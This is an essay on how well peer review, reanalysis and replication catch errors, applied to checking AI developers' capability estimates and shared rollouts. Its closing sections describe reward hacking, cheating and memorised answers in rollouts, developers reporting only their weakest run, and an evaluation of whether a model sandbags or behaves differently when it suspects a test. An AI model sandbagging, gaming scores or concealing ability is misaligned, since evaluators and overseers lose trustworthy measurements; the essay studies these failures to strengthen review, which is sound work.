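A reviewer might miss a planted flaw because recognising it takes judgement. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, tested whether people could detect discrepancies, meaning statements or results that could not all be true, which should be easier. They used a published report on stem cell treatment for heart failure that contained 39 of them. One was a figure of 18.1% for a group of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5% of the group. In another, a measurement fell from 1,546 to 1,539, but the table gave the change as −29.3.

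In one study, 260 readers in seven countries looked for discrepancies in tables and figures. They found 4.7% of the discrepancies on average, and 62% found none. Half of the readers were medical students and the median reading time was 20 minutes, so it would be wrong to apply the 4.7% to professional reviewers. But the median non-student also found none. Readers who had published research and spent at least the median time found 11.5%.

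Part of the problem was that readers did not do what Cole and colleagues had asked. Only 30% later described searching both of the main tables for discrepancies. Many said they had been looking at the results for possible conclusions, or comparing the two groups of patients. When Cole and colleagues showed them the full list of errors, only 22% of those who gave an opinion still thought the report's conclusion was correct. So the readers had trouble finding the errors but could judge them well enough once they had them. This is an argument for AI developers to give reviewers specific checks instead of asking for general comments.

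Adding reviewers helps less than it would if each had an independent chance of finding every error, because some errors are much harder to see than others. Three reviewers who each have an independent 30% chance of finding an error will together find it 66% of the time. In the heart report, however, 82% of readers missed even the easiest discrepancy, and none of the 260 noticed that the report implied a score of −24.8 for one patient on a heart failure scale that has no negative values. If every discrepancy had been equally easy to find, at 4.7% per reader, the chance of all 260 missing a particular one would have been about four in a million. Additional reviewers evidently tend to find the same easy errors again. A second reviewer with a different speciality would probably help more than one like the first.

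### Training, specialists and checklists

Journals have tried to improve these rates, without much success. In the *BMJ* trial, one group of reviewers attended a day of training and another worked through a package at home. On the next paper, both groups found about one more major error than the untrained group (2.96 and 3.14, against 2.13), but six months later the advantage was no longer statistically significant. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, looked at studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection, from 2.7 errors out of nine to 3.25.

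Specialist help looks more promising. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis of 22 trials, found no clear effect from training but a benefit from adding a statistical reviewer. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* reports that junior researchers with some training and an online checklist were more accurate than the journals' usual process at detecting inadequate reporting in clinical trials. The checklist covered information authors should have supplied, so this result shows that the reviewers could notice omissions, not that they could tell whether the supplied information was true.

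Noticing omissions is a large part of reviewing a worst-case estimate, because the main worry is a method that the developer never tried. Medicine has had decades to agree on what a trial report must contain, but reviewers of malicious fine-tuning have no list with a comparable history and must work out for themselves which kinds of training, tools and retries the developer should have included.

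### AI systems as readers

An AI system can check every percentage in every table, but the evidence from 2025 on how well such systems find errors is mixed. Guijin Son and colleagues (2025) built a test called SPOT from published papers with errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model they tried, OpenAI's o3, missed most of the known errors, and most of the problems it reported were not among them. In *To Err Is Human*, Federico Bianchi and colleagues (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as those in formulas, calculations and tables. Human experts confirmed most of the reported mistakes they examined.

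Son and colleagues started from known errors and could count the ones a model missed, whereas Bianchi and colleagues mainly checked whether the reported errors were real, so their result doesn't show how many others the papers contained. Both studies also predate today's models, which are much stronger than o3 or GPT-5, so the miss rate in SPOT is a poor guide to what a reviewer with a current model would overlook.

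For a capability study, AI readers would probably help most by catching the kind of error that readers of the heart report missed, such as a total that doesn't add up or a figure in the paper that contradicts the model card. OpenAI's two gpt-oss documents contained several such mismatches.

### Predicting which findings will hold up

Reviewers who cannot name an error may still sense that a result is unreliable. Researchers have tested this by asking experts to predict which published findings other teams would be able to replicate with new data. Some studies use surveys, and others use prediction markets, where participants trade contracts that pay out if a finding replicates and the market price serves as the estimated probability. Anna Dreber and colleagues ran such a market on psychology findings in 2015, and Colin Camerer and colleagues ran another in 2018 on social science experiments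 from *Nature* and *Science*. In *Predicting replicability* (2021), Gordon, Viganola and colleagues pooled four such projects, covering 103 findings. They concluded that the scientific community has information about which findings will replicate, and that both surveys and markets can reveal it.

*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* tested a third approach, in which participants discussed the claims in groups before settling on their predictions. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* compared several methods on papers that researchers posted early in the pandemic, before peer review. The table gives the percentage of claims that each method classified correctly.

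| Method | Claims | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Structured groups | 25 from earlier replication projects | 84% |
| Prediction markets | The projects that supplied those 25 | 71% to 86% |
| Surveys | The same projects | 58% to 86% |
| Final market price | COVID-19 preprints | 69% |
| Survey average | COVID-19 preprints | 72% |
| Five top-ranked survey forecasters | COVID-19 preprints | 76% |
| Starting price based on P values alone | COVID-19 preprints | 76% |

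The 84% is 21 claims out of 25, so the underlying accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 94%. The groups also had an advantage over some earlier forecasters, because every claim in their set had gone through a replication large enough to detect a somewhat smaller effect than the original one. A replication that is too small can fail by chance, and a forecaster who was right about the finding is then scored as wrong.

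How much skill these percentages show depends on the base rate, the share of findings that replicate. If half of them replicate, always predicting success will be right 50% of the time, so an accuracy of 75% reflects real knowledge. But 75% is a poor result if 90% replicate, because always predicting success will then be right 90% of the time. In the large replication projects, the share has varied from about a third to about two-thirds, so most of the forecasters in the table did better than a fixed guess would have.

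The experts did not clearly do better than a simple rule that uses only P values. A P value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect, and almost every paper reports one. In the COVID-19 project, the market's opening prices depended only on the original P values and classified 76% of the claims correctly. After the experts had traded, the figure was 69%. The percentages and significance levels imply that the set had only about 29 claims, so the difference is two claims and shouldn't be taken as evidence that the experts did harm. But the project provides only weak evidence that expert reading added something to the P value.

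*Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* found a correlation of 0.48 (margin of error 0.11 to 0.69) between survey forecasts and replication outcomes in 26 experiments. Across 41 experiments, the survey forecasts and market prices correlated at 0.90, so asking people gave nearly the same information as having them trade.

Overall accuracy would be an especially misleading grade for reviewers of worst-case estimates. Suppose that 10 of every 100 such estimates wrongly conclude that a model is below the threshold. A reviewer who approves all 100 is right 90% of the time but catches none of the errors. A reviewer who catches three of the ten wrong estimates and objects to nine of the 90 sound ones is right only 84% of the time, but is far more useful to anyone worried about a dangerous release. A fair grade should include both the share of wrong estimates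 the reviewer catches and the share of sound ones the reviewer rejects. The trials at medical journals measured mainly the first.

Forecasters predicted only whether the same experiment would give a similar result again. The equivalent for a capability study is predicting whether a second team that followed the developer's recipe would also score about 41. The most important question for an open-weight release is how much better a more inventive team could do, and nobody in these projects had to predict that. Reviewers could make such a prediction, for example by writing down the score they expect from a strong independent attempt, but outsiders would have to make many such attempts before anyone could tell how good the predictions were.

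### Review before the results exist

Reviewers' opinions of a method can depend on whether the result is positive. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, describes a trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each read one of two versions of a paper. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference between treatments. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and gave the positive version higher marks for methods, although the methods were identical.

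A similar bias could affect the review of a capability study in either direction. A reviewer who expects the model to be safe may question a low score too little, and one who distrusts the developer may question it too much. Reviewing the methods before the results exist prevents this.

Some journals publish registered reports, for which reviewers assess the question and design before the researchers collect data, and the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the outcome. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) compared registered reports in psychology with ordinary papers and found that the registered reports supported their first hypothesis far less often. The most likely reason is that the researchers had less to gain from a positive result and less freedom to adjust the analysis until they got one. But researchers may also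 choose this format for riskier hypotheses, or to repeat findings they already doubt, so early review may not explain the whole difference.

The journal's commitment probably matters as much as the reviewers' skill, because it binds both the journal and the authors before either knows the result. A comparable agreement for a worst-case estimate would fix the training methods, the tasks and the capability threshold in advance, and oblige the developer to publish the scores even if they were alarming. The gpt-oss review came early, but OpenAI's thresholds were undisclosed, so it lacked the part of a registered report that limits the authors.

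Improving a study's design does not always change its result. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole et al., 2020), a collaboration among many psychology laboratories, tested this. An earlier project had failed to replicate several findings, and critics blamed some of the failures on protocols that the original researchers had not endorsed. The collaboration put revised protocols through expert peer review before collecting data, then ran both the revised and the earlier versions with much larger samples. The revised protocols produced effects about as small as the earlier ones did, and on the whole far smaller than those in the original papers.

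The experts may have been unable to tell which details of a protocol mattered. Alternatively, most of the original effects may have been tiny or absent, in which case no protocol could have recovered them and the reviewers had nothing to find. *Many Labs 5* rules out only the narrower claim that the flaws critics had pointed to generally explained the failures. Similarly, the ProtocolQA-like training that METR requested tested only one explanation for gpt-oss's low score, and another kind of training might still have raised the score.

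### How far the results carry over to gpt-oss

The gpt-oss reviewers had several advantages over a typical journal reviewer. METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang could question OpenAI's researchers, read rollouts from the o4-mini experiments, and ask for new training data and tests, whereas the *BMJ* reviewers spent about two hours on a paper and could not question its authors. Their expertise differed, so they should have been less likely to find the same errors. They also commented before OpenAI had the final gpt-oss scores, so those scores could not influence their view of the method. The gpt-oss reviewers would probably have found more than 30% of the flaws in a document with planted errors, though nobody has tested this.

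The gpt-oss reviewers also worked under limits that the journal reviewers did not have. Their question session lasted an hour, and OpenAI excluded recommendations that it could not carry out within 14 business days. More importantly, OpenAI chose what they saw. In the planted-error trials, every flaw was in the manuscript, so a perfect reviewer would have found them all. The chance that a review catches an error is the chance that the error leaves a trace in the material reviewers receive, multiplied by the chance that they notice that trace. The medical trials estimate only the second chance, at roughly 0.25 to 0.33 for a single reviewer looking for planted flaws. Even if the gpt-oss reviewers doubled the upper figure, to about 0.66, they would catch only a third of the errors if half of the errors left no trace in what OpenAI gave them.

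For errors in the choice of training data, v was high because OpenAI described the data in detail, and METR did find a gap there. For faults in the gpt-oss runs themselves, v was close to zero because the reviewers had read rollouts from a different model. More hours with the same documents would have raised d for errors in the choice of data, but would not have helped the reviewers find faults in the runs.

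## What reanalysis shows and what only new data show: economics, psychology and medicine

Reviewers who have a study's data as well as its description can catch mistakes that aren't visible in the paper. Economists have checked one another's published work this way for decades. Some of these checks led to agreement that there was an error, while others led to years of argument over whether there was one.

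### What counts as a failed replication

In *The Meaning of Failed Replications*, the economist Clemens (2015) blames much of the arguing on vocabulary. Clemens counts 41 conflicting definitions of replication in a post for the Center for Global Development, a think tank. Clemens proposes calling a check a *replication test* only if it should give the same number as the original, apart from chance. A check is a *robustness test* if the checker has changed something that could legitimately change the number. Each test has two forms, which the table applies to the developer whose model solved 41 of 100 tasks.

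| Clemens's term | What the checker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replication: verification | Runs the analysis the paper describes on the same data | Scores the stored attempts again and finds that six crashes counted as failures |
| Replication: reproduction | Applies the same methods to a new sample from the same population | Retrains the model by the same recipe and tests it on new tasks from the same pool |
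| Robustness: reanalysis | Changes the analysis | Counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded |
| Robustness: extension | Uses data from a different population or time | Runs the same procedure on tasks from another field |

Clemens's "reanalysis" is narrower than the ordinary sense of the word, which also covers verification.

A failed replication test means that one of the two teams was unlucky, made a mistake or cheated, whereas a failed robustness test means only that the result depends on a choice on which competent researchers may disagree. Clemens thinks that using one name for both makes authors defensive and less willing to share data. It also rewards critics for searching for a statistical model in which the result disappears, and anybody who tries enough models on a dataset will eventually find one. Clemens classified 12 of 34 prominent critiques as replication tests,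 and in three of those the original authors denied that anything substantial had failed.

Clemens cites the dispute over Emily Oster's claim that hepatitis B could help explain the ratio of men to women in Asia as one that went well. The main critics said they disagreed with Oster's choices and never called the result a failed replication. Oster later refuted her own claim with new data and won wide praise for it.

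The distinction is useful for capability estimates. If outsiders reach 63 with a better training method, they refute the developer's conclusion, but in Clemens's terms this is not a failed replication of the developer's result of 41. Outsiders can therefore overturn a safety conclusion without accusing anyone of bad work, which might make developers somewhat less reluctant to let them try.

*Replication Talk Costs Lives* (2015), a direct reply to Clemens, argues against separating replication from robustness testing. One practical difficulty with the separation is that "the same analysis" means the analysis the original paper describes, and papers often leave out decisions that matter.

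### Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a study of public debt and economic growth in 20 advanced economies. For 1946 to 2009, they reported average growth of about 3% to 4% a year when a country's debt was below 90% of its annual output, and −0.1% when it was above. Politicians who wanted to cut public spending cited the paper widely.

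Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, could not reproduce the result. According to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), his professor, Robert Pollin, at first assumed Herndon was wrong and took about a month to change his mind. Reinhart and Rogoff had posted their country data online but had not said exactly which series, years and methods they used. In April 2013 they sent Herndon their working spreadsheet, and eleven days later Herndon, Pollin and Michael Ash released a critique.

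Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, calculated that growth above the 90% line averaged 2.2%. They found several reasons for the difference:

- A formula in the spreadsheet stopped five rows too early and dropped Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.
- Reinhart and Rogoff had left out some early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand.
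- They had averaged by country, so that a country with one year of high debt counted as much as a country with 19.
- Someone had copied New Zealand's figure as −7.9% instead of −7.6%.

The next table shows what average growth above the 90% line would be if one corrected everything except the items listed.

| Left uncorrected | Growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet formula | 1.9% |
| Omitted years | 1.9% |
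| Country weights | 1.9% |
| Omitted years and country weights | 0.3% |
| Formula, omitted years and country weights | 0.0% |
| All of these and the copying mistake | −0.1% |

The famous error in the spreadsheet formula lowers calculated growth by only 0.3 points on its own. The omitted years and the country weights lower it far more together than separately, because of New Zealand. New Zealand's growth averaged 2.6% over its five years of high debt. Reinhart and Rogoff kept only 1951, when the economy shrank by 7.6%, and their weighting made that year one-seventh of the result. Without New Zealand, the average of the other six countries in their calculation is about 1.2%.

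How much of the gap was due to error depends on whether leaving out some years was a mistake or a legitimate choice. Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged the formula error and defended their weighting. The undisputed mistakes account for about 0.4 of the 2.3 points between −0.1% and 2.2%. Counting the omitted years as an error raises that to 2.0 points and leaves hardly anything to the weighting. The omission probably is an error by Clemens's rule, because the paper did not mention it. The weighting is more clearly a matter of judgement. Herndon and colleagues call it arbitrary but concede that 19 years of British data may not deserve 19 times the weight of one year in New Zealand, since growth in one year is related to growth in the next.

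A reviewer with only the paper could have questioned the weighting but could not have seen the formula, and even the public data were not enough to reveal it. If a developer published its tasks and scores but kept its scoring program private, outsiders would be in roughly the position Herndon was in before he received the spreadsheet.

The corrected figures did not settle the economic question either. Growth in the highest debt group was still a percentage point lower than in the group below it. Quartz's *After Crunching Reinhart and Rogoff's Data, We Found No Evidence* explains that slow growth causes debt, because recessions reduce tax revenue and raise spending, so the correlation alone can't show whether debt also causes slow growth. Averaging the same 20 countries more carefully will not answer that question.

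### Deworming in Kenya

Reinhart and Rogoff's critics could point to a formula that everybody agreed was wrong. The deworming dispute was harder to resolve, even though both sides had the same data.

Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer (2004) studied 75 primary schools in western Kenya, where a charity phased in treatment for intestinal worms across three groups of schools. They reported that treatment cut absence by about a quarter, and that untreated children, including those in neighbouring schools, also benefited because fewer worms were spreading. Test scores did not improve. The study helped persuade governments and donors to pay for mass deworming.

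About a decade later, Alexander Aiken, Calum Davey and other epidemiologists re-examined the study using data and code that Miguel and Kremer had provided. They repeated the original analysis, correcting mistakes, and also analysed the trial afresh by the conventions of epidemiology. Clemens classifies the repeated analysis as a replication test in which the coding error is real but its relevance is disputed, and the fresh analysis as a robustness test.

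Both sides agreed on the main coding error. To estimate the benefit to neighbours, Miguel and Kremer meant to count the pupils in all schools up to six kilometres away, but their code included only the 12 nearest schools. After the correction, the estimated benefit to schools three to six kilometres away was no longer distinguishable from zero, but the direct effect on attendance at treated schools remained.

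The two teams disagreed about what the correction meant. Aiken and colleagues added up the corrected effects, including those for distant schools, and found that the overall benefit was now small and uncertain. Miguel and Kremer, replying with Joan Hicks, argued that the estimate for distant schools had become so imprecise that including it only added noise. They said that if only neighbours within three kilometres are counted, the overall effect on attendance is about as large as first reported.

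The fresh analysis caused a sharper disagreement. Davey and colleagues analysed the two years of the trial separately, a cautious approach when schools enter a programme at different times, and found weaker evidence for an effect on attendance than in the combined data. They also worried that how the researchers had recorded attendance might have biased the result. Hicks, Miguel and Kremer answered that splitting the years discards useful comparisons and makes a real effect harder to detect. They also objected that the reanalysts had counted some pupils as treated before they received any medicine, and said that the effect lost statistical significance only with several questionable choices combined.

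The authors have a good case on statistical power, since a weaker test can make almost any true effect look uncertain. But analysing each period separately is a natural precaution in a trial of this design, so the epidemiologists were not merely hunting for a null result. The data cannot show which approach is right. Another trial, with an agreed analysis, could at least show whether the attendance effect appears again. In a district with fewer worms, though, that trial would be an extension rather than a replication, and its result might legitimately differ.

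A dispute over gpt-oss could easily take the same form if two teams had all the scores but disagreed about how many attempts an attacker would make.

### How often the same data give the same answer

Several large projects have measured how often published results survive such checks. The most extensive is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its 865 researchers (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026) drew on papers from 2009 to 2018 across the social and behavioural sciences.

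The most common obstacle was unavailable data. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, sampled 600 papers and obtained the original authors' data for about a quarter of them. They could test 143 papers, including some whose datasets they rebuilt from the sources. According to the published abstract, 53.6% of those reproduced precisely and 73.5% at least approximately, which for most figures meant within 15%.

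The success rate depended heavily on what the authors had shared. In the accepted manuscript, Miske and colleagues report reproducing 88% of papers at least approximately when they had data and code, 73% when they had only data, and 38% when they had to rebuild the data. Some of this gap may arise because careful researchers are probably more willing to share, but much of it must come from decisions that a paper doesn't describe. Failing to reproduce a number from the published description is therefore weak evidence that the number is wrong.

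*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur et al., 2026) examined 110 recent papers from journals that require authors to share data and code. More than 85% of the claims were reproducible. Teams then tried other reasonable analyses, and 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and kept their direction. That share was lowest, at 45%, when teams changed how the outcome was measured. Brodeur and colleagues call their sample an optimistic upper bound, because these journals enforce their sharing rules and many others don't.

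For SCORE, Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues gave the data from each of 100 studies to at least five analysts, who worked independently and each reported one main result (*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*). In 74% of the 504 analyses, the analyst reached the same conclusion as the original paper. Among analyses whose effect sizes could be compared with the original, only 34% gave nearly the same size. For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst agreed with the original conclusion. If each analyst independently had a 74% chance of agreeing with the original, all five would agree about 22% of the time, so the disagreements were somewhat concentrated in particular studies.

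The two projects' findings on expertise seem to conflict. Brodeur and colleagues found that more experienced teams reported less robustness, whereas Aczel and colleagues found no such pattern with their analysts' self-rated statistical skill. This may be because the tasks differed. Brodeur's teams were looking for weaknesses in a published result, which experience probably helps with. Aczel's analysts were each giving their own best answer, and experts can differ about that as much as anyone. Most of Aczel's analysts also rated themselves highly, which left little variation to study. When an AI developer's data are reanalysed, a report of no problems from an inexperienced reanalyst should probably count for little.

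### How often new data do

Psychologists made the best-known large-scale attempt to repeat experiments. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported replications of 100 studies from three leading journals. Of the original studies, 97% had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the replications did, and the effects in the replications were on average about half as large as in the originals.

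Daniel Gilbert, Gary King and colleagues (2016) argued that these numbers were weak evidence about the original studies. Some replications differed greatly from the original experiments. In one case, the original researchers had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while the replicators asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. Gilbert and colleagues also found that about 60% of replications succeeded when the original researchers had endorsed the plan beforehand, compared with about 15% when they had not. They concluded that the data were consistent with a high rate of true findings.

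Christopher Anderson and colleagues (2016), who had worked on the replications, replied that the comparison did not show that poor protocols caused the failures, because authors who privately doubted a finding may have been less willing to endorse an attempt to repeat it. Anderson's group thought the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic readings and justified neither. *Many Labs 5* later tested the critics' explanation directly and found that few of the effects replicated even when experts had reviewed the protocols, which favours the reply.

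A more radical objection would make almost every failed replication worthless. Mitchell (2014), in *On the evidentiary emptiness of failed replications*, argues that an experiment can go wrong in so many practical ways that the most likely explanation for a failure is always a mistake by the replicator. This is much too strong for psychology. Mistakes can also produce positive results, as can chance or reporting only what worked, so there's no reason to blame errors only for failures.

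Mitchell's argument is stronger for dangerous capabilities than for psychology, where successes and failures would deserve similar scrutiny. A model that breaks into a realistic test system without cheating has shown that it can, because luck rarely produces a long chain of correct steps, but a failure may reflect only poor tools or training.

The newest large replication project tried to avoid the weaknesses that critics saw in 2015. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested 274 claims from 164 papers, again as part of SCORE. They used original materials where they could, sent each plan to reviewers beforehand, and mostly used samples large enough to be very likely to detect an effect of the original size. 49.3% of papers replicated by the usual standard, a significant result in the same direction. The median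 correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

Even this careful project could not produce a single success rate. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions of success and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The most generous definition pools the original and new data, so the original result counts as evidence in its own favour. The strictest requires the original effect size to fall within the replication's margin of error. Anyone who repeats a capability study will face the same problem. If a second team gets 47 instead of 41, the score has changed but is still below 60, so the teams should decide beforehand whether they are testing the score itself or whether it falls below 60.

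The table sets the main results side by side.

| Check | Project | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, same analysis | Miske and colleagues | 54% of papers precisely, 74% at least approximately |
| Same data, same analysis | Brodeur and colleagues | Over 85% of claims |
| Same data, other analyses | Brodeur and colleagues | 72% of significant estimates |
| Same data, other analyses | Aczel and colleagues | 74% of analyses reached the same conclusion |
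| New data | Tyner and colleagues | 49% of papers |

Subtracting one row from another would be misleading, because the projects tested different papers and counted different things. Brodeur and colleagues also report a rate of 87% for checks that brought in new data, which is well above 49%. But some of that data came from more recent rounds of a survey that the original study had used, and checks of that kind keep much of the original design.

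*Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* examines whether papers that pass one of the SCORE checks tend to pass the others. It finds only weak relationships among reproducibility, robustness and replicability, with correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. Economics had the lowest estimated replication rate of any discipline, 43%, and nearly the highest reproduction rate, 70%. Education had a replication rate of 63% and a reproduction rate of 25%. Some of these estimates rest on very few papers (13 replications in education, for example), so the ranking of disciplines is unreliable. The project also mostly tested robustness on papers whose results had already been reproduced, which distorts at least one of the correlations. Still, nothing in these results suggests that a correct calculation makes replication unnecessary.

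### How a correct calculation can fail to replicate

The simplest reason is luck combined with selective publication. The original studies in SCORE's replication project had a median sample of 206. In a sample of that size, the standard error of a correlation is about 1/√(206 − 3), or 0.07, so a correlation must reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, about 30% of studies will find a significant result, and those studies will report a correlation of about 0.18 on average. If journals publish mainly significant results, readers will see these inflated estimates and few of the others.

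Reanalysing one of those data files will give 0.18 again, because the file contains the lucky sample. More careful analysis of the same data won't lower the estimate to 0.10, but a new sample probably will, because nobody has selected it for its result. Tyner and colleagues replicated only positive findings, and they give this selection as one reason to expect some decline.

Selective analysis is a similar problem. A researcher may try twenty models and report only the one that gave a significant result, and the reported calculation will be correct. A reanalyst has a better chance of detecting this, because the result will often vanish under the other nineteen models. An effect may also be real but specific to a place or period, so the original study and the replication can get different results and both be right.

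A developer has the opposite incentive to a psychologist, since it usually wants a low score. If it trains the model five times, gets scores from 41 to 52, and reports the 41, outsiders who receive the data from that run will confirm the 41 exactly. If they retrain the model, they will probably get a higher score, and they will also learn how much the score varies between runs, which they can't learn from a single run. Honest developers face a milder version of the problem when they can afford only one run and it happens to produce a low score.

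New data also have limits. Tyner and colleagues point out that an original study and its replication can share a design flaw, and then both produce the same misleading result. For a worst-case estimate, the obvious shared flaw is a weak training recipe, which faithful replications would not expose, however many were run.

### When the data are false

Anyone who reanalyses data assumes that they record something that happened. In December 2014, *Science* published a study by Michael LaCour and Donald Green reporting that a single doorstep conversation with a gay canvasser could produce a lasting increase in support for same-sex marriage. The data were available, and the published statistics followed from them.

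The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla admired the study and set out to run one like it. In their pilot, far fewer people agreed to take part than LaCour had reported. When they contacted the survey company they believed had done the work, it said it knew nothing about the project. With Peter Aronow, they then checked the published data for signs of fabrication. The answers at the start of the study closely matched those in an existing national survey, and people's later answers were more stable than real respondents' usually are.

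They published their findings in May 2015. Green, who had not handled the raw survey data, asked *Science* to retract the paper, and the journal did so that month. LaCour admitted misdescribing the study's funding and the payments to participants but stood by the results.

Broockman and Kalla had not completed a replication when they raised the alarm, so replication alone doesn't explain the discovery. Attempting one showed them that the reported response rate was implausible, and a call to the company and a reanalysis prompted by suspicion supplied the evidence. Other people could have run the same statistical tests on the same file months earlier, but they had no particular reason to.

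In 2016 Broockman and Kalla published their own canvassing experiment, on prejudice against transgender people, and found that a conversation of about ten minutes reduced it for at least three months. A claim similar to LaCour's was therefore at least partly true, although his data were not credible. If they had only run their experiment and compared the conclusions, they might have taken the result as support for LaCour's paper. A successful replication is evidence that an effect exists, but it provides little evidence that the first team did what it reported.

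Fabrication is easier to detect in detailed records. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 randomised trials submitted to it between 2017 and 2020. Carlisle had individual patient data, a spreadsheet with a row for each patient, for 153 of them and only the manuscript for the other 373. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2021) reports false data in 67 of the 153 trials with spreadsheets (44%) and in 6 of the 373 without them (2%). Carlisle used "zombie" for trials with so much false data that nobody should trust them, and counted 40 in the group with spreadsheets and 3 in the other.

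The spreadsheets contained problems that don't show up in a summary table, such as blocks of values copied from one set of patients to another. An average and a standard deviation can look ordinary even when half of the rows are duplicates.

The difference between 44% and 2% overstates how much the spreadsheets helped. For part of the period, the journal's editors requested spreadsheets when they already had doubts about a trial, and later they requested them for all trials from certain countries, so the trials with spreadsheets probably contained more false data to begin with. Carlisle also made the judgements alone, knowing which trials came with patient data, and there was no independent way to confirm most of those judgements. Even so, selection would have to be extreme to explain a more than twentyfold gap. It seems very likely that many of the 373 trials without spreadsheets contained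 false data that Carlisle could not see.

Carlisle needed the individual patient data behind the averages to find this, but he didn't need new patients. The closest equivalent in a capability study is the set of rollouts behind each score.

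## What shared rollouts and logs can and cannot verify

A developer can let outsiders inspect its worst-case estimate by sharing the rollouts, the scoring program and the settings of each run. Rollouts are more detailed than the patient spreadsheets Carlisle examined, because they include what the model wrote as it worked. They are also far longer, sometimes millions of tokens each, and the developer usually decides which ones outsiders get.

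### What a reviewer can settle by reading

A reviewer who has the rollouts and the scoring program can recompute the score. In the example of the model that solved 41 of 100 tasks, a reviewer who looked at the records would easily notice the six attempts on which the scoring program crashed, because each would have a finished answer but no verdict. If another AI model did the grading, the reviewer can grade some of the answers by hand and see how often the two grades differ.

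Reading the failed attempts shows why the model failed, and many of the reasons are unrelated to ability. The model may have refused, and OpenAI recommends that every report state how many attempts were spoiled by refusals. The task may have been broken, for instance by a missing file or a grading rule that required details missing from the instructions. Faulty tools leave error messages, and an attempt that ran out of budget stops partway through, sometimes close to a solution. A failure is good evidence of low ability only if the model tried, had working tools and enough time, and still went wrong.

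Weak harnesses are harder to spot than broken ones. On OpenAI's cyber ranges, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction, which preserves the relevant facts when a long attempt exceeds the model's context window. If a harness lacked compaction, someone reading the rollouts might see the model repeating steps and blame the model's ability rather than the harness.

Reviewers need to read successful rollouts too, since discounting reward hacking roughly halved METR's estimate for GPT-5.4. A model that looks up an answer online leaves a record of the search. Memorised answers are harder to detect, because the model gives the right answer, perhaps with suspiciously little work. OpenAI suggests testing whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it, but the reviewer needs the model as well as its records to run that test.

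Records of individual attempts also let a reviewer calculate figures that the developer did not report. Suppose the model attempted one task 16 times and succeeded twice, and the reviewer thinks an attacker would try four times. There are C(16,4) = 1,820 ways to pick four of the recorded attempts, and C(14,4) = 1,001 of them contain only failures. The estimated chance of at least one success in four tries is therefore

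1 − C(14,4)/C(16,4) = 1 − 1,001/1,820 = 45%

Putting the raw success rate of 12.5% into 1 − (1 − p)^4 gives 41%. This method underestimates the result on average when p is estimated from a few attempts.

The estimate depends heavily on what the reviewer finds in the rollouts. If one of the two successes was a cheat, the estimate drops from 45% to 25%. If both were genuine but broken tools caused two of the failures, excluding those failures raises it to 51%. The reviewer can also calculate the cost per success, which is $200 for two successes in 16 attempts at $25 each. OpenAI advises reporting such figures where possible because a model with a low success rate may still be dangerous if an attacker can afford to keep trying.

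Sixteen attempts provide little evidence about how often an attacker who makes hundreds would succeed. Even for an attacker who makes four, 16 failures don't rule out a high chance of success. The true success rate could be as high as 17% per attempt (the 95% upper limit, if attempts are independent), which would give the attacker about a 53% chance of succeeding at least once, whereas the formula gives 0%.

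### What the records leave out

Most obviously, reviewers cannot tell from shared rollouts whether the developer left out other runs. If a developer did five training runs and shared complete, unaltered rollouts from only the weakest, nothing in them would show that the other four took place.

Rollouts also cannot show what different training would have achieved. They can suggest what to try, since a model that keeps failing at the same step probably needs training on that step, but someone has to do the training to find out whether it helps.

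A model may also deliberately underperform on a test, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI describes a test by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, in which GPT-5.5 had reason to think that high scores might block its release or lead its developer to remove the ability. It still answered correctly 100% of the time on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task. In 52% of those attempts, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with 0% in the comparison cases. GPT-5.5 may therefore have answered honestly because it thought somebody was checking. Reviewers who saw only the scores would have little reason to suspect sandbagging. The reasoning gives them cause for doubt, but it can't show how the model would behave if it suspected nothing.

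Finally, readers cannot confirm from a rollout's text which model wrote it. The most likely problem is an honest mistake, because developers save many versions of a model during training and may test the wrong one. OpenAI's two gpt-oss documents, for example, covered different versions. A dishonest developer could also share rollouts from a weaker model, and readers would be unlikely to notice.

### How many rollouts to read

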